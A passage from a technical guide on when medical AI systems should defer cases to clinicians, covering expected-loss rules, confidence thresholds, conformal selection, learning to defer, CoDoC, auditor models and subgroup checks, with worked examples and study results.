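2. If a radiologist decides, misses contribute 0.036 × 0.10 × 20 = 0.07 and false alarms 0.964 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, which makes 0.12.
3. With the cost of the reading, deferral comes to 0.42.

The hospital should therefore defer these films to clinicians unless a reading costs more than 0.60. This answer depends heavily on the harm assigned to a miss. If a miss were only five times as bad as a false alarm, the AI's expected loss would be 0.18, less than the cost of the reading alone. Clinicians and managers have to agree on these values before anyone builds the rule, because an algorithm can't determine them.

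Setting the penalty for expert review too high can stop a system from deferring any cases. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) simulates a language model that can pass questions to a busy expert. A wrong answer carries a penalty of 2 units, so once the penalty for a review is 3 or more, the best policy is never to defer. The system then accepts every answer from a model that is right 67.8% of the time.

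If all errors are equally harmful and the clinician's time is free, the rule simplifies to deferring whenever the clinician is at least as likely to be right as the AI. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that no other rule makes fewer errors on average. However, both probabilities are hard to estimate for an individual case. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019), which tested the idea on the diagnosis of diabetic eye disease, stresses that the hospital needs such estimates for clinicians as well as the algorithm.

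### When the clinician fails on the same cases

Deferring the cases that are hardest for the AI can be a mistake. The table shows why, using three invented groups of 100 effusions each.

| Kind of effusion | AI detects | Radiologist detects | Gain from deferring all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated, with visible fluid | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| Untreated, with fluid hardly visible on the film | 30 | 30 | 0 |
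| Treated, with a tube | 95 | 97 | 2 |

The AI does equally badly on the first two groups. Deferring the visible effusions to the radiologist finds 60 more of them, but deferring the hidden ones takes 100 readings and finds no more unless the radiologist can order another test.

Complementarity is the extent to which the AI and the clinician err on different cases. Suppose each is right on 90 cases out of 100. If they get the same ten wrong, no routing rule can do better than 90, but if they have no errors in common, a perfect rule would reach 100. Real rules fall short of 100 because each case must be routed before anyone knows whether the AI or the clinician is right.

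In *MPD²-Router*, Zhan (2026) studied AI and ophthalmologist errors on eye photographs for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. When Zhan sorted the photographs by signs that the AI was unreliable, such as an unfamiliar kind of image, harm from the AI's errors rose steeply as these signs increased, while harm from the ophthalmologists' errors stayed about level. When the photographs were sorted by the shape of the optic nerve, which indicates the risk of glaucoma, harm from both rose. An image of a kind unfamiliar to the AI is therefore a better candidate for deferral to a clinician than one on which glaucoma is hard to judge.

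### Four kinds of routing rule

Routing rules differ mainly in how much information they need.

| Rule | Cases that go to a clinician | What the hospital needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed exclusion | Every case in a named subgroup | A feature that the software or staff can check on each case |
| Confidence threshold | Cases on which the AI's confidence is low | The AI's scores, and recent cases with confirmed diagnoses |
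| Guaranteed error rate | Cases the AI can't decide within a set error limit | The AI's scores, and confirmed cases that resemble the new patients |
| Learning to defer | Cases on which the clinician is likely to do better | Confirmed cases with both the AI's and the clinicians' own answers |

### Fixed exclusions

A fixed exclusion keeps a named subgroup away from the AI, for example everyone under a certain age, every film from one scanner or every blurred image. The hospital sets it up as follows:

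1. Describe the subgroup by a feature that is known before the AI gives its answer.
2. Check on confirmed cases that clinicians do better than the AI in this subgroup.
3. Have the software or staff check the feature on every new case and route the matching ones to a clinician.
4. Route cases to a clinician as well when the feature is missing from the record.

Approved products already have such exclusions. The FDA's 2018 authorisation of IDx-DR, software for diabetic eye disease, covered adults with diabetes and images from one camera model, the Topcon NW400. It excluded patients with symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters, and the software gives a result only if the images are good enough. Patients who fall outside these limits need to be examined another way.

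Clinicians can understand a fixed exclusion and check that it works, and it doesn't depend on the AI's confidence. But it ignores differences within the subgroup. Most of the 800 films without a tube, for example, show healthy patients whom the AI had correctly cleared. Exclusions work best when the subgroup is small or when the AI does badly on nearly all of it, as with images from a make of scanner that was missing from the training data.

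### Confidence thresholds

To set a confidence threshold, the hospital runs the AI on recent cases with confirmed diagnoses and sorts them by the AI's confidence. For each possible threshold, it calculates the share of cases the AI would keep (the coverage) and the AI's errors on those cases. The hospital then chooses a threshold and tests it on new cases.

Under the expected-loss rule, this approach is right when deferring has the same expected loss *c* for every case. The AI should then answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − *c*. For example, if radiologists are wrong on 10% of films and each reading adds a loss equal to 0.02 of an error, *c* is 0.12, and the hospital should defer every film on which the AI's confidence is below 88%.

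That calculation assumes that clinicians are equally good on every case and that the AI's confidence is well calibrated. It also treats all errors alike. If a miss is much worse than a false alarm, the hospital should set a higher confidence threshold for "no effusion" than for "effusion". The AI also makes many systematic errors with high confidence, and a confidence threshold does not route those cases to clinicians.

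### Rules with a guaranteed error rate

A threshold that kept errors below 5% on past cases may not do so on new ones, especially if the hospital set it using few cases. Conformal methods allow for this uncertainty. They compare each new case with a calibration set of cases whose diagnoses are known, and keep the average error rate below a chosen limit. *Act or Defer* describes one such method, StratCP, which Harvard's Zitnik Lab released in 2026. It can be added to an existing model without retraining it.

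StratCP first selects the patients on whom clinicians can act straight away:

1. For each new patient and possible diagnosis, it calculates a confidence score.
2. It turns the score into a p-value, which is small if few calibration cases without that diagnosis scored as high. In the usual formula, if 4 of 999 calibration cases lack the diagnosis but score at least as high as the new patient, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.5%.
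3. It selects the patients with the smallest p-values, stopping where the expected share of wrong diagnoses among them would exceed the limit. In the standard procedure, with 100 new patients and a limit of 5%, it can select ten patients if the tenth-smallest p-value is no more than 0.5%.

StratCP refers everyone else to a clinician or for further tests, with a list of possible diagnoses. It builds these lists using only calibration cases that it would also have deferred, because deferred patients are harder to diagnose than average. Among deferred patients, the list then contains the true diagnosis at a chosen rate, such as 95%. The method can also favour lists that make clinical sense, such as two neighbouring stages of the same eye disease.

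In a test with 39 eye conditions, where at most 5% of the selected diagnoses were allowed to be wrong, StratCP selected 119 patients on average, with an error rate of 4.8%. A standard conformal method selected only 98, with an error rate of 4.0%. For a gene mutation that matters in treating brain tumours, 4.6% of StratCP's positive calls were wrong, compared with 9.6% for the standard method.

The guarantee holds on average over many batches of patients, not for every batch. It also holds only while new patients resemble the calibration set, so a new scanner can invalidate it. Because it covers the selected patients as a whole, the errors may all fall in one subgroup. For example, the chest-tube model is wrong on 36 of the 812 films it clears, or 4.4%. Under a 5% limit on wrong "no effusion" answers, it could still clear all 812, including the 28 untreated effusions. To prevent this, the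 hospital would have to apply the limit to each important subgroup separately, which takes many more labelled cases.

StratCP also doesn't account for how well clinicians do on the cases it defers. It limits the AI's errors, but whether deferred patients are better off depends on the care they then receive.

### Learning to defer

Learning to defer builds the clinician's errors into the rule. Let *h*(*x*) be the AI's answer on case *x*, *m* the clinician's answer and *y* the true diagnosis. The routing rule *r*(*x*) is 1 if the case goes to the clinician and 0 if the AI decides. Training looks for the rule that minimises

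*L*(*h*, *r*) = average of [(1 − *r*(*x*)) · *ℓ*(*h*(*x*), *y*) + *r*(*x*) · (*ℓ*(*m*, *y*) + *c*)],

where *ℓ* is the harm of an answer given the true diagnosis and *c* is the cost of the clinician's time. In words, each case counts the AI's loss if the AI keeps it, and the clinician's loss plus the cost of asking if it doesn't.

Computers can't easily minimise this expression directly, because *r* jumps between 0 and 1. For the simple case where all errors count the same and asking is free, Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible answer. A model that chooses between "effusion" and "no effusion" gets a third output, and the three outputs *q* add up to 1. The training loss on each case is

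−log *q*(true diagnosis) − [1 if the clinician was right, 0 if not] × log *q*(defer).

When the clinician was wrong, only the first term of the loss remains, and the model learns the diagnosis as usual. When the clinician was right, the model can also lower its loss by giving more probability to "defer". With enough data and a flexible enough model, training with this loss leads to the best possible rule. If the AI's best answer has an 80% chance of being right and the clinician has a 90% chance, the ideal outputs are 0.8/1.9 = 0.42 for that answer and 0.9/1.9 = 0.47 for "defer", so the case goes to the clinician.

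Training the classifier and the routing rule together lets the classifier specialise. A small classifier that can't learn every kind of case can concentrate on those where clinicians are weak. But it may then do badly on the cases it was meant to hand over, which is dangerous if a clinician is unavailable and someone uses its answer anyway. Hospitals that buy their classifier usually can't retrain it this way, but they can train the routing rule alone, which researchers call two-stage learning to defer.

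The main obstacle is data. For each training case, the hospital needs the confirmed diagnosis and an answer that a clinician gave without seeing the AI's. Researchers have often simulated the clinicians instead, as Mozannar and Sontag did in their chest X-ray experiment.

Zhan's glaucoma system extends the method to a choice among 12 experts, not all of whom are available for every case. It penalizes a missed glaucoma more than a false alarm and adds a penalty for using each expert. On 899 test images, accuracy rose from 75.5% for the AI alone to 96.0%, with 43.7% of cases deferred. Specificity rose from 72.5% to 97.3%, but sensitivity fell from 93.2% to 88.7%, so the gain came from fewer false alarms.

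These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit. The AI had learned from only one of the three image collections and was right on just 49% of another, so almost any help would have improved it. No ophthalmologist's decisions existed for that collection, so Zhan had to use artificial labels instead. The system also leaves a case with the AI when no expert is available, whereas many hospitals would rather have the case wait.

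Zhan's comparisons show why the rule should include the cost of clinicians' time. Without that cost and the other controls on routing, the system deferred 96% of cases to clinicians and its accuracy fell from 94.7% to 93.4%, averaged over ten training runs. With limits on deferral, accuracy rose from 89.7% to 94.2% as the share of cases deferred increased from 20% to 34%, but only to 94.6% when the share reached 50%.

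### CoDoC: learning from scores and past readings

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) is the best-known clinical study of deferral. Google researchers published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, after a preprint by Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*. The method combines the simplicity of a confidence threshold with a comparison against clinicians. For each past case, it needs the AI's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's reading and the confirmed diagnosis (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*). It doesn't need the images or access to the AI's internal workings.

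1. The developer collects these three items for a set of past cases.
2. For each level of the AI's score, CoDoC estimates how often the AI and the clinicians are right on diseased and on healthy patients. Few cases have exactly the same score, so it smooths the estimates over neighbouring scores.
3. It calculates the clinicians' advantage at each score. The developer chooses how much sensitivity counts relative to specificity.
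4. It defers new cases whose scores fall where the clinicians have the advantage. This is typically a band in the middle, while the AI decides cases with very low or very high scores.

Smoothing matters when there are few diseased patients, because many bands then fit the past cases equally well and some of them work badly on new ones. With large datasets, searching for the best thresholds without smoothing gave nearly identical results.

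The team tested CoDoC on past mammograms from the UK and the US. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in the UK, and a further opinion may settle disagreements, while one radiologist reads each mammogram in the US.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| UK: AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| UK: first radiologist alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| UK: two radiologists with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
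| UK: CoDoC with two radiologists, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| UK: CoDoC with two radiologists, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| US: AI alone | 86.7% | 70.0% |
| US: one radiologist | 96.7% | 84.5% |
| US: CoDoC with one radiologist | 96.7% | 90.9% |

The UK test included 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a cancer confirmed within 39 months. This long follow-up includes cancers that may not have been visible at the time, which helps explain the low sensitivities. The main reported result was 25% fewer false positives than the usual double reading, with the same detection rate and about a third as many readings. The rounded specificities in the preprint imply a reduction in false positives closer to a fifth.

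The more sensitive setting would have found about 14 more cancers than double reading but raised about 250 more false alarms. The team counted this as no loss of specificity because it had allowed for a decline of up to 5 percentage points. A screening programme might disagree, since a 5-point decline would mean recalling 50 more healthy women for every 1,000 screened.

The US result is the clearest example of complementarity. The AI was worse than the radiologists on both measures, yet the combination produced fewer false alarms than the radiologists alone without losing sensitivity. However, the sensitivity figures are based on only about 30 cancers.

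In the tuberculosis test, the AI or a radiologist used a chest X-ray to decide who should have a sputum test. The data came from 23,954 people at three centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, and the team tried CoDoC with five commercial AI products. The study left out children under 15 and people without a valid X-ray, so a hospital relying on these results would need the same exclusions. For three products, CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without a meaningful loss of sensitivity, while deferring a quarter to a third of cases. For the two most accurate products, it brought no significant improvement.

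To see whether a better rule could have helped with those two products, Dvijotham and colleagues trained CoDoC on the test cases themselves and allowed it to defer cases in up to ten separate bands of scores. Even with this unfair advantage, it did hardly better than the AI alone. For these products, the score contained almost no information about when to trust the radiologist instead. A rule that also used the image or the patient's record might do better. A hospital can run the same check on its own past cases before it invests in a score-based rule.

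CoDoC also deferred to clinicians more often for women over 70, even though CoDoC had no information about age. The UK system's AI had lower specificity than the radiologists in this group. Deferral recovered much of the lost performance but did not raise it above the radiologists' level. A fixed exclusion, which would send all of these women to clinicians, might do as well or better. A hospital can combine the two by sending excluded patients to clinicians first and applying the learned rule to the rest.

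All these results come from simulations on past cases. The simulations assume that clinicians would read a deferred case as they did originally, when they didn't know that an AI had deferred it.

### Deferring with the AI's advice

A clinician who takes over a case can read it with or without the AI's output. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) therefore gives the routing rule three options: let the AI decide, defer to a radiologist, or defer to a radiologist who also sees the AI's output.

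The researchers used a public collection of 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI assistance. The AI covered 14 findings, such as a fracture or an effusion, and they scored accuracy separately for each finding on each X-ray.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists with AI assistance | 92.3% |
| Ordinary learning to defer | 92.0% |
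| Learning to defer with the guidance option | 97.5% |

Ordinary learning to defer was no better than the AI alone. With the guidance option, accuracy rose by more than 5 points while the system deferred 38.2% of decisions. A simple network for choosing among the options also did better than one trained with a formal learning-to-defer loss, so the loss's theoretical guarantee did not lead to better results on a dataset of this size.

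The best routing rule used only the name of the finding as input. It reached 97.5% accuracy, and adding features from the X-ray image made it less accurate. In effect, it had learned a short list of which option works best for each finding. A hospital could write such a list by hand after an audit, and clinicians could check it. But the rule makes the same choice for every patient being checked for the same finding, so it can't pick out the untreated patients among those with a possible effusion.

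There are other reasons for caution. No radiologist had read every film, so Sun and colleagues pooled the readings into one artificial "expert", and an individual radiologist may have quite different strengths. It is also puzzling that ordinary learning to defer failed, since the AI was better than the radiologists on some findings and worse on others, and choosing the better one for each finding should have brought some gain. The researchers suspect that the rule overfitted the small dataset, in which case the result is weak evidence about deferral in general. They found the same ranking on two larger collections, where ordinary learning to defer did beat the baselines, but they had to simulate the effect of AI assistance there.

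*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil et al., 2026) develops the theory for choosing both an expert and the information that expert receives. Advice is worth providing if it reduces the expert's expected loss by more than the penalty set for providing it. The best choice can therefore be a less experienced doctor with the AI's advice rather than a specialist without it. This could be useful at night, when specialists are scarce, but the paper contains no medical experiments.

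### Deferral by language models

All of these rules can work with a language model if it provides a usable score, but getting one is harder than with an image classifier. A language model can state its confidence in words, but *OmniMed-Jev* reviews evidence that medical models' stated confidence is a poor indicator of whether they are right. Its alternative is to have the model assign a probability to each answer on a given list instead of writing the answer as text. In three of four kinds of task, this made the probabilities match the results far better, with about the same accuracy. Differences in training may account for part of the improvement.

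*Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2025) compared two ways to measure the confidence of a model that read spinal scan reports and decided whether nerves had too little room. One was the probability that the model wrote in its answer, and the other was a small classifier trained on the model's internal numbers. On average, confidence differed from actual results by 27 percentage points for the written probability and 1 point for the classifier, which was also better at identifying the cases to defer. A hospital that uses a commercial model over the internet usually can't access these internal numbers, so it may have to rely on a fixed exclusion or a score from a separate model.

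When Strong and colleagues' system defers a report, it also gives its best reason for the diagnosis and its best reason against it. In a pilot study, 20 people judged the 30 most uncertain cases and saw these reasons whenever they disagreed with the model. All 20 became more accurate with the reasons, and on average they also did better than the model alone. The participants were biomedical researchers without special knowledge of the spine, so a radiologist might benefit less.

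A language model can also pass a case to another model. In *ConfTriage* (2026), a language model estimates whether a lung nodule is malignant from a description of its size, shape and texture, and passes uncertain cases to a specialised image classifier. This saves clinicians' time, but by the same expected-loss rule, the classifier has to do better than the language model on the cases it receives. If both models were trained on data from similar patients, they may well fail on the same cases.

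## Checking that the routing rule catches the systematic errors

A fixed exclusion always sends cases from a known weak subgroup to clinicians. A rule based on confidence, or trained on past errors, may instead send them doubtful cases from other groups and leave the systematic errors with the AI. A hospital should therefore test whether such a rule catches the kind of error that prompted it.

### Why a model can be confident and wrong

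A model's confidence depends on how strongly the features it uses point to one answer, even if they are the wrong features. Suppose the chest-tube model used only two features and calculated the log-odds of an effusion, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), as

−4 + 6 × (tube visible) + 1 × (fluid visible).

A treated effusion scores 3, which is a probability of 95%. An untreated effusion scores −3, which is a probability of 5%, so the model answers "no effusion" with 95% confidence. If a treated patient's tube is only half in view and counts as 0.5, the score is 0 and the probability is 50%. A confidence threshold would send this patient to a radiologist but not the untreated patient, whose effusion the model missed.

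Consistently wrong training labels can also make a model confident in the wrong answer.

Deferring uncertain cases to clinicians can raise accuracy overall while lowering it in a subgroup. Suppose a model is 95% accurate on 900 common cases and 40% accurate on 100 subgroup cases, and the hospital defers the 200 cases with the lowest confidence.

| | Common cases | Subgroup | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
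| Cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors | 45 | 60 | 105 |
| Accuracy before deferral | 95% | 40% | 89.5% |
| Cases deferred | 185 | 15 | 200 |
| Errors among the deferred cases | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| Accuracy on the cases the AI keeps | 97.9% | 36.5% | 91.4% |

If clinicians decide all the deferred cases correctly, errors in the subgroup fall from 60 to 54, so a hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would think the rule was working. But within the subgroup the rule does worse than chance, because picking 15 subgroup cases at random would have caught nine errors on average instead of six.

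### Margin distributions

Jones and colleagues explain this pattern using the margin. A case's margin is the model's confidence if its answer is right, and minus the confidence if it is wrong. With a threshold *τ*, the model withholds its answer on every case whose margin lies between −*τ* and *τ*. Its accuracy on the remaining cases is

*A*(*τ*) = (share of margins above *τ*) / (share above *τ* + share below −*τ*).

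Raising the threshold raises a group's accuracy if it removes a larger share of the group's wrong answers than of its right ones. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of symmetric distributions including the bell curve, a group's accuracy rises steadily with the threshold if it starts above 50% and falls steadily if it starts below 50%.

For example, suppose the margins in two groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is also 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 88%. In a group that starts at 95% accuracy, the model keeps 74% of cases and is right on 99.5% of them. In a group that starts at 40%, it keeps 33% of cases and is right on 32% of them. Far more of the second group's cases go to clinicians, but the answers the model still gives for that group are less accurate than before.

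Jones and colleagues tested confidence thresholds on five datasets in which models tend to learn a misleading cue. They grouped the cases in each dataset by the correct answer and the cue. For example, one group in the X-ray data had effusions but no support device.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Accuracy in the worst group as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photographs | Gender | Falls |
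| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Rises at some thresholds, falls at others |
| CheXpert-device | Pleural effusion on X-rays | Support device | Rises at some thresholds, falls at others |
| CivilComments | Toxic online comments | Mention of Christianity | Rises at some thresholds, falls at others |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rises slowly |

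Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. The gap between groups widened even on MultiNLI, where every group gained. When coverage fell to 50%, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. The X-ray result also shows that starting above 50% accuracy does not guarantee that a group will gain. The worst group there started above 50%, but its margins had a long tail of confident errors, which the theorem for symmetric distributions doesn't cover.

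To measure how unevenly groups benefit, the team compared each model with a hypothetical one that has the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but spreads them across groups without favouring any. In the worked example, the subgroup would get about 33 right answers and 39 wrong ones under this benchmark, an accuracy of 45% instead of 36.5%. The real models fell well short of the benchmark in their worst groups, and on the X-rays they did so at every threshold.

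When the team used group-robust training, which concentrates on the group with the highest loss, accuracy became much more even across groups. Withholding uncertain answers then helped every group, although small gaps to the benchmark remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. Retraining can therefore make a confidence threshold work where it previously failed, if the developer has the group labels. Only one of the five datasets is medical, so a hospital shouldn't assume that its retrained model will behave the same way.

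### Rare conditions in intensive care

A confidence threshold can also fail without any known shortcut. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, studied models that predict which of 25 conditions, such as acute kidney failure, a patient in intensive care has. One of them, MedFuse, combines chest X-rays with measurements from the patient's record. Its average AUROC was 0.739 when it answered for every patient, but 0.705 across a range of confidence thresholds. Withholding uncertain answers made the model worse at ranking the remaining patients. Some of the drop comes from the strictest thresholds, which leave very few patients with a given condition.

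MedFuse appeared well calibrated on the usual measure, with probabilities that differed from actual frequencies by an average of 2 percentage points, but among patients who had the condition the difference was 49 points. Part of that larger difference is unavoidable. If 10% of similar-looking patients have a condition and the model gives each of them a 10% probability, it is perfectly calibrated, yet its probability is 90 points too low for those who have it. The 49-point difference is therefore weak evidence that the probabilities are wrong, but it does show the danger of relying on them for deferral, because the model in this example would rule out the condition in the ill patients with 90% confidence.

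Withholding answers gave worse results for conditions with larger errors among ill patients, in all three models that combined X-rays with records. Rescaling MedFuse's probabilities by a single factor left the 0.705 unchanged, because the same patients still had the lowest confidence. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the figure to 0.764, but the gains varied between conditions and were rarely statistically significant, and the average calibration error more than doubled. All these results come from one intensive-care dataset.

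### A systematic error that confidence catches

Confidence is more useful when the model has little evidence for any answer than when it has strong evidence for the wrong one. Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026), in *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, trained three kinds of network to outline liver tumours on CT scans. Of the 103 training patients, 1.9% had less than 5 mL of tumour, compared with 31.4% of the 118 patients in the larger test set. All three networks failed completely on most of these small tumours, marking either nothing or the wrong place.

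For the convolutional network, deferring the 30% of cases with the lowest confidence cut the rate of complete failures from 28.8% before deferral to 7.2% among the remaining cases. Two-thirds of the deferred patients had less than 5 mL of tumour, although the rule used no information about tumour size. Confidence also identified poor outlines better than the size of the predicted tumour did.

This result probably overstates how well the rule would work in a hospital. In 22 of the 35 deferred cases, the network had marked no tumour, which the team counted as zero confidence. Every patient in the test had a tumour, so an empty output was always wrong. In practice many patients have no tumour, and the same rule would defer every patient the network had correctly cleared. The published figures imply that the other 13 deferrals caught six of the 12 remaining complete failures. Random deferral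 would have caught one or two, so confidence also helped identify failures when the network had marked a tumour.

The transformer network made many of the same errors with high confidence. On scans where it missed the tumour completely, the highest probability it gave anywhere in the scan averaged about 0.98, compared with 0.41 to 0.46 for the other two networks. So even if a hospital knows that its model fails on small tumours, it has to test that particular model to find out whether a threshold will catch those failures.

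### An uncertainty measure that separates nothing

Developers sometimes replace the model's own probability with a more elaborate measure of uncertainty, such as Monte Carlo dropout. They run the model several times on the same image with random parts of the network switched off, and measure how much the answers vary. *An explainable dual-branch transformer–ConvNeXt framework for robust lung histopathology classification* (Sunitha and Vellingiri, 2026) applies this method, with 20 runs per image, to a model that classifies lung tissue as benign or as one of two types of cancer.

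The average variation was 0.0261 for the 114 wrong answers and 0.0269 for the 2,136 right ones. Deferring the images with the most variation therefore left accuracy almost unchanged. Yet the errors were systematic. After the team adjusted the decision thresholds, 133 of the model's 134 errors confused the two cancers with each other.

Sunitha and Vellingiri blame the training, which deliberately kept probabilities away from 0 and 1 and so reduced the variation between runs. Switching off parts of the network also changed its answers very little. So the measure may be at fault, since most of the images the model confused seem to be close to the boundary between the two cancers, where its ordinary probabilities could still identify them.

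An earlier benchmark, *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022), found that none of the advanced confidence scores it tested consistently beat the model's ordinary output probability. That probability is a sensible starting point, and a vendor who offers a more complex score should show that it catches more errors.

### Routing under dataset shift

A routing rule that works well may fail when the images change. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compares two learned routing rules with five uncertainty measures on photographs of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. It tests all seven on ordinary photographs and on copies with added blur or noise.

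On the ordinary photographs, both learned rules improved accuracy at first, but accuracy on the photographs not deferred began to fall once one rule deferred about 15% of photographs and the other about 40%. One rule had learned a shortcut, mostly deferring photographs that showed glaucoma, whether or not the AI was right about them. On noisy photographs, this rule was more likely to defer the AI's right answers than its wrong ones. Small changes in the penalty set for deferral also caused large jumps in the number of cases deferred.

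Most of the uncertainty measures did better. SWAG did best, and it kept working on noisy images. It uses training to estimate a range of plausible parameter values, draws ten networks from that range and measures how much their answers differ. Monte Carlo dropout did worst, lowering accuracy even on the ordinary photographs.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to learned rules. Neither rule was trained on clinicians' readings, so the study didn't test the main advantage of learning to defer, which is that a rule can learn which cases clinicians read better than the model. Artificial noise is also milder than some real changes. On photographs from a camera absent from the training data, none of the models classified glaucoma acceptably, and the study didn't compare deferral.

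Even a useful uncertainty measure can't fully compensate for a large shift. Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, trained a model on digestive tract images of one resolution and tested it on images of other resolutions. Its AUROC was 0.723, compared with 0.994 when training and test images came from the same mixture. The small training set in the shifted test, 837 images, accounts for some of the difference. Deferring the most uncertain three-quarters of the images raised accuracy on the rest from 68% to 85%, but a hospital would gain little from a model that handles only a quarter of cases and gets about one in seven of those wrong.

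Thresholds may not transfer between hospitals either. For the transformer network, Kutlu and colleagues set a threshold that kept 70% of cases in their smaller test set but only 41% in the larger one. For the other two networks, the thresholds kept 8 to 13 percentage points more cases than intended.

Clinicians' performance can also change, and a learned rule may keep sending cases to a team whose performance has dropped because of fatigue or staff turnover. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) addresses this by giving the routing rule a recent history of each expert's results. In the paper's experiments, which included medical diagnosis, this rule adapted better than earlier methods.

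### Auditor models

An auditor model is a second model that estimates whether the main model is wrong or unreliable in each case. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, used auditors to decide when to hide an AI's advice from emergency clinicians. At triage, the AI predicted whether the patient would die or be transferred to intensive care, and at discharge, whether the patient would return within 30 days.

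The team took the clinicians' original decisions from the records of two US hospitals and simulated how AI advice would change them. The simulated clinicians followed the AI only when it predicted a worse outcome than they had. In those cases, they always followed it for patients who were elderly, had several chronic conditions, took many medicines or had a severe complaint, and 20% of the time for everyone else. The table gives the AUROC for each arrangement, using the best of three auditing methods.

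| Task and hospital | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with all advice | Clinicians with audited advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

Hiding doubtful advice helped where the clinicians were better than the AI, because it stopped them from following bad advice. Where the AI was better, it also deprived them of advice that would have helped. Clinicians given audited advice did better than both clinicians alone and clinicians given all the advice in only one of the four cases. These figures depend on the clinicians' simulated behaviour, and real clinicians might trust the remaining advice more once they know an auditor has checked it.

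The auditors also learned from the main model's errors on its own training cases, where a model usually makes fewer mistakes than on new patients. A developer should train an auditor on cases that the main model wasn't trained on, and retrain it when the main model or the patients change. Otherwise the auditor can miss new kinds of error.

Predicting how often the AI is wrong isn't enough if some errors do much more harm than others. Suppose an auditor for the chest-tube model is given only the model's answer and whether the film shows a tube.

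| Model's answer | Tube | Films | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | No | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| No effusion | Yes | 32 | 8 | 25% |
| Effusion | Yes | 168 | 16 | 10% |
| No effusion | No | 780 | 28 | 4% |

If the auditor defers films in order of error rate, it reaches the 28 untreated effusions last, because they are grouped with 752 films of healthy patients. If it weights errors by harm, as in the previous section, it defers the films in the bottom row before those in the top row, but it would have to defer all 780 to catch the 28. To defer only those 28, it needs evidence of fluid that the main model doesn't use.

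Such evidence could come from other models that read the same images. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) built a set of models to rate confidence in a brain-haemorrhage detector's output. The models don't need access to the detector's internal workings, so a hospital could use this approach with a closed commercial product. The team tested it on 2,919 scans.

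However, models trained on similar data often make similar mistakes. The three liver-tumour networks failed largely on the same patients, and averaging their outputs did no better than the best single network. Before relying on agreement between models, a hospital should check that the auditing models are correct on the cases that the audited model is known to get systematically wrong.

An auditor can also serve as a monitor. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a system that raises an alert when the share of cases with a high predicted error passes a set limit.

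### The checks to run

The hospital should finalize the model, the routing rule and the threshold before testing them together on new cases with confirmed diagnoses. It needs the AI's answer on every case, including those the rule sends to clinicians.

1. Calculate coverage in each subgroup, and separately for patients with and without the disease.
2. Calculate accuracy, sensitivity and specificity in each subgroup, both for all cases and for those the AI keeps.
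3. Count the known systematic errors and calculate the share that the rule defers. Compare this with the share of all the subgroup's cases that it defers.
4. Repeat the calculations for each site and type of equipment, and again after any change to the model, the threshold or the patients.

In the worked example, the AI keeps 79% of common cases and 85% of cases in the subgroup, where it is usually wrong. The rule defers 67% of the errors on common cases but only 10% of those in the subgroup. The 10% figure is based on 60 errors, so its margin of error is about 8 percentage points, which is small enough to conclude that the rule misses most of the subgroup errors.

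The overall share of errors deferred doesn't show whether a rule catches the systematic ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* reports that withholding 1.8% of a model's answers removed 35.3% of its errors, though the study tested only one pair of thresholds. The rule in the worked example defers a similar share of errors, 34%, but leaves 54 of the 60 systematic errors with the AI.

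Coverage alone can also be falsely reassuring. In *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?*, Nazarov, Gharib and colleagues (2026) set a threshold so that the AI would keep about 90% of patients and refer the rest to clinicians. The AI kept 94.1% of benign cases and 83.4% of cancers, so cancers were more likely to reach a clinician. But it still misclassified 46 of the 221 cancers it kept as benign.

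These checks become harder once the rule is in use and the AI decides the remaining cases alone. The hospital should therefore have clinicians read a random sample of those cases, plus extra cases from the subgroup where the AI is weak.

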